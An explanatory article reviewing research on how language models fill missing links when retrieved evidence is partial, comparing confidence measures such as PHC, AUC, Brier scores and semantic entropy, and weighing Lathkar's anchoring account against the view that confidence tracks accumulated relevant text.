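# How language models fill gaps in partial evidence, and why their confidence in wrong answers can rise

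## Gaps in evidence and ways of measuring a model's confidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often receive a question together with passages that a search tool has found. The passages may be true and on topic but still lack a fact that the answer needs. The model sometimes supplies the missing fact itself and gets it wrong without expressing doubt. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and about whether a little evidence can leave a model more confident in a wrong answer than no evidence at all.

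In an invented example, a model must answer the question "Which river runs through the birthplace of the founder of the Corrick Clock Company?" Answering it takes three facts: who founded the company, where that person was born, and which river runs through the town. The model receives the first two, that Ada Renshaw founded the company and that Renshaw was born in Harnby, but no passage mentions a river.

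The model could decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. It could look for more evidence, for instance by running a search on Harnby. It could guess with a warning, saying that towns often take their names from rivers, so there may be a River Harn, but that nothing in the passages confirms it. Or it could answer "the River Harn" without a warning. Both guesses name the same river, but the second gives the reader no sign that it needs checking.

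### Memory, context and sufficiency

A model can get a fact from its parametric memory or from its context. Parametric memory is what the model can recall from training alone (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The context is the text that arrives with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the model answers after a search system has put relevant passages into the context. A multi-hop question needs several facts joined in a chain. Each step is a hop, so the clock question has three. The two passages about Renshaw are partial evidence, meaning that they are true and relevant but lack at least one fact the answer depends on. The missing fact, or missing link, is the river.

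*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a question's context as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The context must include the facts that connect it to the answer. For a question about Bob's birthplace, a context containing only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is likewise insufficient for naming the country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Because the definition requires a plausible answer rather than the true one, a person or a program can apply it without knowing the correct answer.

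That definition does not depend on what the model remembers, although Joren and colleagues do consider memory when describing how a model should behave. Their ideal model answers when the context and its parametric knowledge are together enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) include memory in their measure of sufficiency. They define an evidence state as a question paired with a particular subset of its supporting evidence. They sample several answers from the model in that state and use the share that are correct as the state's success rate. By this measure, the same passages can be enough for one model but not for another.

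The two notions often differ, so an "insufficient" label doesn't mean that an answer will be wrong, or even that it is a guess. If Harnby were a real town that a model had read about in training, the clock passages would still be insufficient by the definition in *Sufficient Context*, but the model might answer correctly every time.

### Partial, irrelevant, misleading and conflicting evidence

Partial evidence is easy to confuse with other kinds of bad context. A passage on how to oil a pendulum would be irrelevant to the clock question. A passage that puts Renshaw's birth in the wrong town would be misleading, and together with the true passage it would make the evidence conflicting. Partial evidence contains no false statements but lacks some of the information needed to answer the question, and a gap is harder to notice than an error.

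The difference matters because misleading text can greatly change a model's accuracy. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 920 yes/no health questions. The models averaged 82.4% accuracy with no document, 91.6% with a correct document and 42.5% with an incorrect one. When they saw both documents, accuracy was 82.5% with the correct one first and 71.4% with the incorrect one first. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* also found that misleading context often leads models to give confident wrong answers. We can't assume either result applies to partial evidence, because a model that repeats a false document is following the evidence it was given, while a model filling in a missing link has no evidence for that link.

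A model that seems to detect missing evidence in an experiment may only be detecting side effects of how the evidence was removed. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates this with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his birth year. Deleting the second passage makes the evidence partial but also shorter, so a detector could spot the gap by counting passages. On one dataset, the count alone ranked the sufficient set above the insufficient one in 89.1% of pairs. Replacing the deleted passage with another about *Parasite* keeps the count fixed, but the substitute may share fewer words with the question. On another dataset, that difference in shared words was enough to order 94.1% of pairs correctly.

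### Missing hops and coarse facts

In the clock example, the river is a missing hop, which means the evidence lacks a whole step of the chain. Evidence can also include the right step but in too little detail. If a passage put Harnby "on a tributary of the Trent", it would narrow down the river without naming it.

*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies this second sort of gap in medicine. In one example, a model is asked which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The answer is "familial hyperlipidemia", but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. Because the passage is accurate and rules out every disease outside that family, Rayeed and colleagues distinguish it from irrelevant or misleading context. They also treat the gap as fixable, unlike many others, because a medical ontology (a structured catalogue of diseases) can turn the family name into a short list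 of candidates. Across 3,444 facts linking drugs to diseases, Wikipedia and PubMed text about the drug named the exact disease for 22.5%, only its family for 13.3%, and neither for the rest.

Automatic checks also miss gaps left by coarse facts. *StepGap* (2026) describes a checker that looks for evidence gaps at each step of a multi-hop answer. Of the 13 gaps it missed, six involved a fact at the wrong level of detail, such as a year where the question wanted a birth date, or a district instead of a municipality. *StepGap* lists separately the cases where the model filled in a wholly absent fact from parametric memory. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should refuse, treats the mismatch in detail as its own category. For example, a model given the speed limits of two cities and asked for the national limit should decline to answer.

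### Why some researchers prefer "confabulation"

A language model's false statements are commonly called "hallucinations". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details from existing knowledge and expectations, without intent to deceive. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, stress that confabulation fills gaps in memory, which fits the River Harn example. They add that models resemble patients in behaviour but not in mechanism. They don't count errors learned from false training data as confabulation, because in those cases the model is repeating misinformation.

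"Confabulation" has official backing too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses it in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for false content that a system presents confidently, and notes a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines. (A term from the clinic for memory disorders is hardly free of that problem itself.)

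Usage of "confabulation" still varies. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. This definition excludes a model that wrote "the River Harn" in every one of ten attempts. For gaps in evidence, a broader definition is more useful, in which confabulation means filling a missing link with a plausible invention presented as fact, whether or not the invention is the same each time.

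### MuSiQue and HotpotQA

Much of the research on partial evidence relies on two collections of multi-hop questions. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built by chaining single-hop questions. A three-hop example is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. For each hop, the dataset includes the sub-question, its answer and the paragraph that supports it. Each question's full context has 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors, which are related passages that don't help answer the question.

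Those records let an experimenter add evidence one fact at a time. Three facts give eight possible subsets, six of which are partial evidence. Some of these are harder to complete than others. A model told that Giles died in Belfast can very likely fill in the other two facts, but to fill in Belfast from those two, it must have learned something about Billy Giles.

Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They discarded opening sub-questions that the 2021 models they trained could answer without any context, but they did not filter later sub-questions, such as the currency of Northern Ireland. A second version of the dataset pairs every question with an unanswerable twin, in which the answer to one randomly chosen sub-question appears nowhere in the context. A human reader checked 50 items from this version and agreed with 45 of the labels marking them as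 answerable or unanswerable, so a few of the gaps may not be real.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is an older and larger dataset of about 113,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some are bridge questions, such as when Radiohead's singer was born, which require the reader to identify Thom Yorke first. Others compare two things. In the usual setting, the model receives the two needed paragraphs shuffled among eight distractors. The dataset marks which sentences support the answer but doesn't record intermediate answers, so it is less suited to adding facts one at a time.

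HotpotQA questions can also have shortcuts. One asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Removing the paragraph about authorship makes the evidence look partial, but the model can still find the answer in the remaining text.

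### Four ways to read confidence

Confidence is a number that represents how sure a model is. There are four common ways to measure it, and they can give different values for the same answer.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to look at its wording. An answer that includes "I am not very sure" gets a low score, and a flat statement gets a high one. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers turn phrases into numbers: people assign values to particular expressions, researchers use a small calibration set to map phrases to values, or a second model judges the phrase in context. However, hedging may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's confidence. Models also hedge rarely, because they tend to give helpful, decisive answers rather than express doubt, according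 to work reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026).

The most specific claim about partial evidence depends on measuring confidence from wording. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) introduces Parametric Hallucination Confidence (PHC), which measures how well an answer's confidence predicts that a better retrieval system would have improved the answer. PHC is an AUC, a ranking score worked through below. In the main experiments, the answer's confidence is calculated from the rate of hedging phrases and the density of named entities. Lathkar concedes that these signals measure answer style and not gaps in knowledge. If more names count as more confidence, "the River Harn in Harnby" would score higher than "a local river" because of the detail the model made up.

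Another method is to ask the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100. This works with any system, but the answers tend to cluster near 100. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Scores that are almost always this high can hardly show a rise in confidence. Li and colleagues also point out that a model that states 80% assigned some probability to writing "80", and it is unclear which number to trust.

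That second number comes from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.65, while their geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.87. Both are in use, and *I-CALM* (2026) warns that scores of this kind depend on the rule for combining tokens and on the answer's length and wording. They mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each answer can score low even though both name the same city. Fixed answer options remove the phrasing problem, but the score then depends on which options are offered. Han and colleagues use only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a model can't indicate that the documents don't settle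 the question. Many commercial systems also don't expose token probabilities, which is one reason stated numbers and repeated sampling are often the only practical choices (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, 2026).

Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a group's share of the probability. If all ten answers name the River Harn, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two rivers, it is about 0.69. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that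 ignores meaning. The method requires generating many more tokens, and the grouping can make mistakes, such as treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

The larger problem for partial evidence is that agreement between samples doesn't expose consistent errors. If two true facts about Ada Renshaw lead a model to name the same invented river every time, its confidence measured by sampling will be near certainty. That is a fair measure of how settled the answer is, but not of whether any evidence supports it.

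No method of measuring confidence is clearly best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes studies that variously favour stated numbers, token probability and sampling. It also shows that which measure looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical. A finding that confidence rose therefore means little without knowing which measure the researchers used.

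### Calibration, the Brier score and AUC

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. One common check sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error. In the health experiment by Han and colleagues, this error averaged 0.057 with a correct document and 0.456 with an incorrect one.

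A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't respond to evidence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time with one fact and 80% of the time with all three, and reports 50% confidence in both cases. Over an equal mix of the two cases, half its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same with one fact as with three. Li and colleagues therefore also require that a change in evidence move confidence by as much as it moves the success rate.

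The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the confidence in an answer, *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *n* is the number of answers. A lower score is better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25.

AUC, also called AUROC, depends only on the order of scores, not on the distances between them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of another, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level. For example, if three wrong answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers have 0.8 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than both right ones, while those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than only the right one at 0.3. The wrong answer scores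 higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67, and in this small set a wrong answer tends to have higher confidence than a right one. Many papers instead report the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, which is 0.33 for the same data.

Now add 0.1 to every score. Each answer is more confident than before, the wrong ones included, but every pair keeps its order.

| Change | Wrong answers | Right answers | Mean confidence when wrong | Brier score | AUC |
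|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.398 | 0.67 |
| Add 0.1 to every score | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.452 | 0.67 |
| Lower one right answer from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.422 | 0.83 |

The AUC stays at 0.67 while confidence in wrong answers rises by ten points. With real models, too, the AUC can stay the same when confidence changes. Li and colleagues took Kimi K2.6's confidence scores on hospital diagnosis cases and applied Platt scaling, a standard correction that stretches or shifts scores without reordering them. The Brier score improved from 0.219 to 0.124, while the AUC stayed at 0.686.

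The last row of the table shows the opposite case, which is easier to misread. The AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.83 because the model's confidence in one right answer fell, while its confidence in the wrong answers did not rise. AUC measures ranking, so a higher AUC does not by itself show that a model has become more confident in its wrong answers. Showing that requires the confidence scores of the wrong answers themselves.

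## The view that one confirmed fact commits the model to a confident guess

Lathkar's *Anchored Confabulation* describes how partial evidence could make a model more confident in a wrong answer. In this account, one confirmed fact acts as an anchor that commits the model to a particular chain of reasoning. The model then fills in the remaining steps from parametric memory and presents the result as fact. A model with one fact out of three could therefore mislead a reader more than a model with none, because its wrong answers would sound more confident.

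### From a hedge to a fluent guess

The clock question can illustrate the steps Lathkar describes. Suppose a search returns passages about the Corrick Clock Company, including one that mentions its London shop, but nothing about who founded it. With no confirmed fact to build on, the model gives a hedged answer, such as that the passages don't identify the founder, though the river could be the Thames.

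Suppose the model is also told that Ada Renshaw founded the company. According to Lathkar, a confirmed fact activates memories about related people and places. The model may recall that many English clockmakers worked in Clerkenwell, a district of London, and write that Renshaw was born there, which leads easily to the Thames. Both invented steps fit the confirmed fact and the passage about the shop, so the answer is fluent, specific and unhedged. If the model receives all three facts instead, it doesn't need to invent any steps.

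On this account, the effect depends on how much the model remembers. A model that had learned little about clockmaking would have nothing with which to fill in the missing steps, so it would keep hedging. This is Lathkar's explanation for why the pattern was stronger in more capable Claude models. However, Lathkar inferred the activation of memories from the models' answers and did not measure their internal workings.

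### What PHC measures

Lathkar's measure, PHC, compares two question-answering systems that both run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plain system retrieves the five passages whose vectors (numerical summaries of meaning) are closest to the question's. The graph system also uses a knowledge graph, a network of about 15,000 statements such as "this film – directed by – this person". This system starts from the people and things named in the question and follows links in the graph for up to two steps.

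Each question gets a label, *G*. The label is 1 if the graph system's answer has a higher F1 score than the plain system's answer, and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and it penalises both missing and surplus words. For a group of questions *S*, with *A* standing for the plain system's answer:

PHC(*S*) = AUC(conf(*A*), *G*)

If we pick one random question where the graph system did better than the plain system and another where it did not, PHC is the chance that the plain system was more confident on the first. Low confidence normally signals that a system needs help, so Lathkar calls a PHC significantly above 0.5 "signal inversion".

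A label of 1 doesn't always mean that the plain answer was wrong. If the correct answer is "pound sterling" and the plain system writes "The currency is pound sterling", the extra words "currency" and "is" reduce its F1 to 0.67 ("the" doesn't count). A graph answer of just "pound sterling" scores 1, so the label is 1 even though both systems were right. If both answers are completely wrong, both score 0 and the label is 0. Lathkar also defines a version of PHC whose label is whether the answer was wrong, but uses it only for tests without retrieval.

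On 500 MuSiQue questions, PHC was 0.528 for two-hop questions, 0.702 for three-hop and 0.634 for four-hop. The graph system did better than the plain system on 48% of the questions in the fifth where the plain system was least confident, and on 71% in the fifth where it was most confident. Of the plain system's wrong answers, 33% had confidence above 0.6 at two hops, 48% at three and 30% at four. Lathkar attributes the peak to three-hop chains being long enough for retrieval to miss a link but short enough for the model to supply a plausible one from memory.

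### Adding correct facts one at a time

Those figures show only a correlation. To test whether missing facts cause the inversion, Lathkar supplied them from MuSiQue's recorded sub-answers, which for the Billy Giles question are Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. According to *ConRAG* (2026), the dataset includes a combination of sub-questions only if each one after the first requires the previous answer.

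Lathkar tested Sonnet 4.6 on 160 three-hop questions, giving it the usual retrieved passages plus none, one, two or all three of the correct sub-answers, in order. If missing facts cause the inversion, PHC should fall towards 0.5 with each added sub-answer, but if the cause is the model's inability to reason through three steps, PHC should stay high. Lathkar scored confidence from the wording of the answers, then repeated the experiment without the retrieved passages.

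| Correct sub-answers added | PHC with passages | *p*-value (with passages) | PHC without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.008 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.0006 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.020 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.214 | 0.541 |

With passages, PHC ended close to chance, which Lathkar takes as proof that missing facts were the root cause. But PHC first rose from 0.613 to 0.656. The first correct fact should have helped the model, yet the model's confidence became a better sign that it had needed the graph system. This rise is the main evidence for anchoring.

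Lathkar kept the labels from the condition with no added facts when calculating the later values. Suppose the plain system first gets a question wrong and the graph system gets it right, so the label is 1. If one added fact then leads the model to the correct answer, the label is still 1, and high confidence in that answer raises PHC. The 0.656 therefore shows that the model was more confident on questions where the graph system had originally done better, but not that the answers given with one fact were wrong.

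The drop at three facts is also less informative than it looks, because the third sub-answer is the answer to the whole question. A model given "pound sterling" can copy it without reasoning across any hops. Four-hop questions are a fairer test, since the final answer is still missing after three sub-answers. PHC fell to 0.486 on these, which supports Lathkar's claim that supplying facts removes the inversion, though the test had only 76 questions.

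### Why Lathkar thinks the passages matter

The first fact raised PHC when passages were provided, but lowered it from 0.594 to 0.534 when they weren't. Lathkar concludes that the spike needs both a confirmed fact and retrieved text, since neither alone produced it. The proposed reason is that passages contain details that seem to support the invented steps. In the clock example, the passage about the London shop makes a Clerkenwell birthplace look plausible, while without that passage Renshaw's name is just another useful fact.

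Lathkar also compared answers with and without passages on 150 of the same questions, with no facts added. PHC was 0.575 without passages and 0.702 with them. Lathkar therefore treats parametric memory as the main source of confident errors and retrieval as a factor that increases them.

However, passages lowered the model's average confidence from 0.882 to 0.611 on questions where the graph system did better, and from 0.866 to 0.522 on the others. The smaller drop in the first group raised the AUC. This fits the idea that incomplete passages fail to discourage guessing, but it doesn't show that they make a model surer of its guesses.

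### The proposed threshold

Lathkar turns the three-hop result into a general rule for how many confirmed facts it takes to anchor a model. For a chain of *n* hops, the threshold is a third of *n*, rounded down:

k\*(n) = floor(n/3)

At the threshold, the model should have enough facts to build a convincing chain but too few to keep it correct. The table compares the rule with the results for Sonnet 4.6, which was given retrieved passages in every case.

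| Hops | Threshold | Predicted effect | PHC as facts are added, starting from none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | floor(0.67) = 0 | No spike | 0.682, 0.676, 0.587 |
| 3 | floor(1) = 1 | Spike at one fact | 0.613, 0.656, 0.595, 0.536 |
| 4 | floor(1.33) = 1 | Weaker spike at one fact | 0.672, 0.649, 0.656, 0.486, 0.533 |
| 6 | floor(2) = 2 | Spike at two facts | Untested |

The two-hop result fits, since with a threshold of zero, adding a fact should never produce a spike. At four hops, Lathkar predicted a small rise in PHC at one fact, but it fell from 0.672 to 0.649. Lathkar calls the test underpowered and suggests that one fact in four gives the model too little to build on.

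The miss looks larger under Lathkar's formula for the size of the spike, in which the rise is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)², where *r* is the threshold divided by the number of hops. (The exponents are Lathkar's rough estimates.) That expression equals 0.148 for three hops (*r* = 1/3) and 0.141 for four (*r* = 1/4). If the same constant applies to both, the four-hop rise should be about 95% as large as the three-hop rise, or roughly 0.04, but the measured change was a fall of 0.02.

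The three-hop result can't count as a successful prediction either, because Lathkar devised the rule to explain it. Other rules fit the two-hop and three-hop data equally well. A threshold of *n* − 2, for example, also gives 0 and 1 but would put the six-hop spike at four facts instead of two. MuSiQue has no questions longer than four hops, so testing the six-hop case would require new data.

With one fact added, PHC was similar at all three lengths (0.676, 0.656 and 0.649). Three-hop questions stand out mainly because they started lower, at 0.613. The apparent spike at one fact that the rule is meant to explain could therefore be an unusually low value at zero facts instead. The result also depends on the confidence measure. The earlier figures, in which three-hop questions had the highest PHC, came from a measure that also accounts for an answer's length and which of the question's entities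 it mentions.

### The danger for step-by-step retrieval

If partial evidence anchors a model, systems that search in stages have a problem. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) introduced one such system, IRCoT. The model writes a reasoning step, the system uses that step to search for more text, and the new text guides the next step. This helps with multi-hop questions because the original question often lacks the words needed to find later facts. A search for the clock company's river won't find a page about Harnby until a reasoning step includes the fact that Renshaw was born there.

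Lathkar predicts that on three-hop questions, such a system reaches the dangerous point after its first search. The model finds Renshaw's name, invents a birthplace in Clerkenwell and searches for rivers there. The next search returns accurate passages about the Thames, so the answer seems to have a source. Lathkar advises retrieving enough evidence on the first pass to pass the threshold, or else retrieving nothing and admitting uncertainty.

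The injection experiment only weakly supports this prediction. Its condition with no added facts already included five retrieved passages, so a system that has completed one search may still match that condition. It matches the condition with one confirmed fact only if the model has extracted a correct sub-answer from the passages. In Lathkar's own test of IRCoT with GPT-4o, the predicted spike did not appear.

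Other research does suggest that search can raise confidence in wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, in three settings: answering from memory, searching when prompted to, and searching after being trained to do so with reinforcement learning. They averaged the model's stated confidence over questions it got wrong in all three settings. On HotpotQA, the average rose from 0.859 to 0.911 and then 0.967. Unlike PHC, this measures confidence in wrong answers directly, and because the questions were the same in each setting, the rise can't be due to a change in which questions the model got wrong.

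However, the result doesn't show that anchoring is the cause. Confidence also rose on Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly single-step questions, from 0.879 to 0.901 and 0.948. A single-step question has no chain of facts, so a confirmed fact can't anchor a guess about the rest. Xuan and colleagues attribute the increase to noise in the retrieved text and did not record whether the model had found some of the facts it needed.

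Tests on newer systems give some support to the idea that early evidence commits a model to an answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds in which ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched for answers. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made nine of the models choose that answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence at once, document order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

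In a separate test, Xiao and Yu had a user suggest a wrong answer before the search began. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of searches that found documents supporting the right answer then fell by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy. An invented birthplace could steer later searches in the same way, at least in some models. But these experiments used misleading documents and suggestions, not evidence that was true but incomplete. They also measured which answer a model chose, not how confident it was.

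### High confidence as a reason to search again

Many systems search again when a model seems unsure. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) describes one called FLARE, which drafts the next sentence and checks the probability of each token. If any probability is low, FLARE uses the draft as a search query and rewrites the sentence. The method is based on the assumption that low probability often indicates a lack of knowledge. If the model had drafted "Renshaw was born in Clerkenwell" with high probability throughout, FLARE would not have searched, and the invented birthplace would have stayed in the answer.

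Lathkar proposes the opposite for types of question where PHC is above 0.5, which is to search again when the answer sounds confident. This can't be a general policy, because PHC was not above chance on two-hop HotpotQA bridge questions. Lathkar first wrote rules by hand that reversed the signal for bridge questions and kept the usual one for simple factual questions. That version averaged an F1 of 0.368 across four datasets, compared with 0.385 for a system that always treated low confidence as the reason to search again.

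A trained classifier did better than the low-confidence rule. Its inputs include confidence and the number of hops, so it can learn when high confidence suggests a wrong answer. Like the rule, it sent 72% of questions to the graph system, and it scored 0.426. The plain system alone scored 0.195, and a perfect choice between the two systems for every question would have scored 0.480, so the classifier closed 81% of that gap. Sending every question to the graph system would have scored 0.472, closing 97% of the gap. The classifier therefore scores lower than using the graph system for everything, but it avoids some graph searches, which use more resources.

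Independent evidence suggests that waiting for signs of doubt misses many errors. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) asked retrieval systems each question five times. For 59% of the wrong answers from a standard vector-based system and 42% from a graph-based one, all five responses agreed. In one case, a system had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. It retrieved material about the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple and answered "Ramesses II" all five times instead of the correct answer, Seti I.

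Julka proposes checking separately whether the answers agree, whether the passages support them and whether the search found a usable route through the graph, rather than treating agreement as a warning. Answers that passed all three checks were right 91.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% overall, but only 7.7% of answers passed. This approach doesn't require knowing in advance which types of question make confidence misleading.

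Lathkar's classifier requires only that some types of question have a PHC above 0.5. The warning about partial evidence depends on a stronger claim, that adding one fact increases PHC. The *p*-values in the injection experiment are for comparisons of each value with 0.5, and none is for the difference between 0.656 and 0.613. The section "Does confidence in wrong answers really rise?" covers the statistical evidence for the spike to 0.656 and Lathkar's checks on it.

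## The view that confidence follows the amount of relevant text

A rival explanation to anchoring is that a model treats each relevant passage as progress towards the answer, so no single fact commits it to a guess. Its confidence would rise as relevant text accumulates, even while the fact that settles the question is still missing.

For the clock question, Lathkar's account predicts the most misleading answers when the model has only the fact that Ada Renshaw founded the company. If confidence instead follows the amount of relevant text, the most misleading answers come when the model also has the fact that Renshaw was born in Harnby. The predictions are further apart on a four-hop question, where Lathkar's threshold puts the spike at one fact and a steady rise in confidence puts the most confident errors at three.

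### Confidence and success on three-hop questions

The main evidence for a steady climb in confidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested four models before applying their own training method, SuffiCE. They used three-hop MuSiQue questions with one supporting paragraph per hop. In a chain question, each hop needs the answer to the one before. One example starts from the most common religion in Southeast Asia (Islam), moves to its first convert (Ali) and ends with the arbitrator Ali appointed (Abu Musa Ashaari). In a branching question, the final hop depends on two independent facts.

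Each question had seven or eight evidence states, ranging from the question alone to the question with all three supporting paragraphs, with various combinations of those paragraphs in between. Every state except the question alone showed exactly three paragraphs, with distractors filling the empty places in a fixed order. The model therefore couldn't rely on counting paragraphs, one of the shortcuts that Chen and colleagues found, but it could still compare how many words the paragraphs shared with the question.

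Success rates came from ten answers per state. The model was told to use its own knowledge as well as the paragraphs and to guess if unsure, so refusals probably don't explain the low success rates.

Confidence came from a separate prompt, before the model had written any answer. The prompt asked whether the information was sufficient to answer correctly and offered two replies: A, to answer now, or S, to seek more information. The confidence is A's share of the probability that the model gives to the two letters:

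*c* = P(A) / (P(A) + P(S))

A model that gives A a probability of 0.5 and S a probability of 0.2 has a confidence of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Confidence also averaged 0.71 on chain questions when the paragraphs for the first two hops were present and the last was missing, but the success rate was 0.06. Confidence rose with each supporting paragraph, while success stayed near zero until the paragraph for the final hop appeared. Branching questions showed the same pattern.

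Unlike PHC, these figures give direct information about wrong answers. Even if confidence had been 1 wherever the model answered correctly, it would still have averaged at least (0.71 − 0.06)/0.94, or 0.69, where the model answered wrongly. But this is the model's confidence that it could answer, and its confidence in the particular answer it then gave might have been lower.

### The same number of paragraphs, but different ones

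Adding a paragraph changes both how much evidence a model has and which facts it has. To separate the two, Li and colleagues compared states that each contained two of the three supporting paragraphs. Success was high only when the pair included the final hop. The untrained model's confidence was similar for all three pairs.

This helps explain the low success rate. A model given the paragraph about Ali's arbitrator can probably infer that the religion is Islam. A model given only the paragraphs about Islam and Ali can answer only if it learned in training who the arbitrator was. High confidence is reasonable in the first case but badly misplaced in the second, yet the model was about equally likely to answer in both.

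The comparison also rules out length as the explanation, because all of these states had three paragraphs. If confidence follows an amount of text, it is the amount relevant to the question.

The four models didn't all err in the same direction, though. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on MuSiQue and both medical datasets, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. Confidence also responded in part to the decisive evidence. Across pairs of states for the same MuSiQue question, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the model. A rise in confidence that was the same whatever the evidence would not increase this correlation. The average mismatch between the two changes was still 0.31 to 0.38.

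### The Senate and New Zealand questions

Confidence climbs less steadily on individual questions than in the averages. Li and colleagues describe two branching questions they gave to Qwen3.5-9B.

The first question asks when the party Alaska usually supports took control of the body that sets the rules of the US House and Senate. One paragraph shows that Alaska votes Republican, and another that the Senate adopts its own rules. The third gives the answer, January 2015, when the Republicans regained the Senate. The second question asks when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. Its paragraphs identify the country as New Zealand, then the people as the Dutch, and finally the date as 13 December 1642, when the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman sighted New Zealand.

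| Supporting paragraphs shown | Senate: confidence | Senate: success | New Zealand: confidence | New Zealand: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Second only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| First and second | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| All three | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

In both cases, confidence peaked when the model had the two preliminary facts but no date, and none of its ten answers was correct. The relevant-text account predicts that the worst point will occur there. But the Senate paragraphs raised confidence a great deal together but not separately, and adding the paragraph that contained the answer then lowered it from 0.50 to 0.11. On the New Zealand question, the paragraph about the Dutch raised confidence far more than the one about the film. A model that simply added up relevant paragraphs would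 not produce the results seen on either question.

A piece of algebra from the same work helps to separate two kinds of error in these numbers. For a question with *m* evidence states, let *c* be the confidence in a state and *p* the success rate. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

mean of (*c* − *p*)² = (mean *c* − mean *p*)² + (1/2*m*²) Σ δ²

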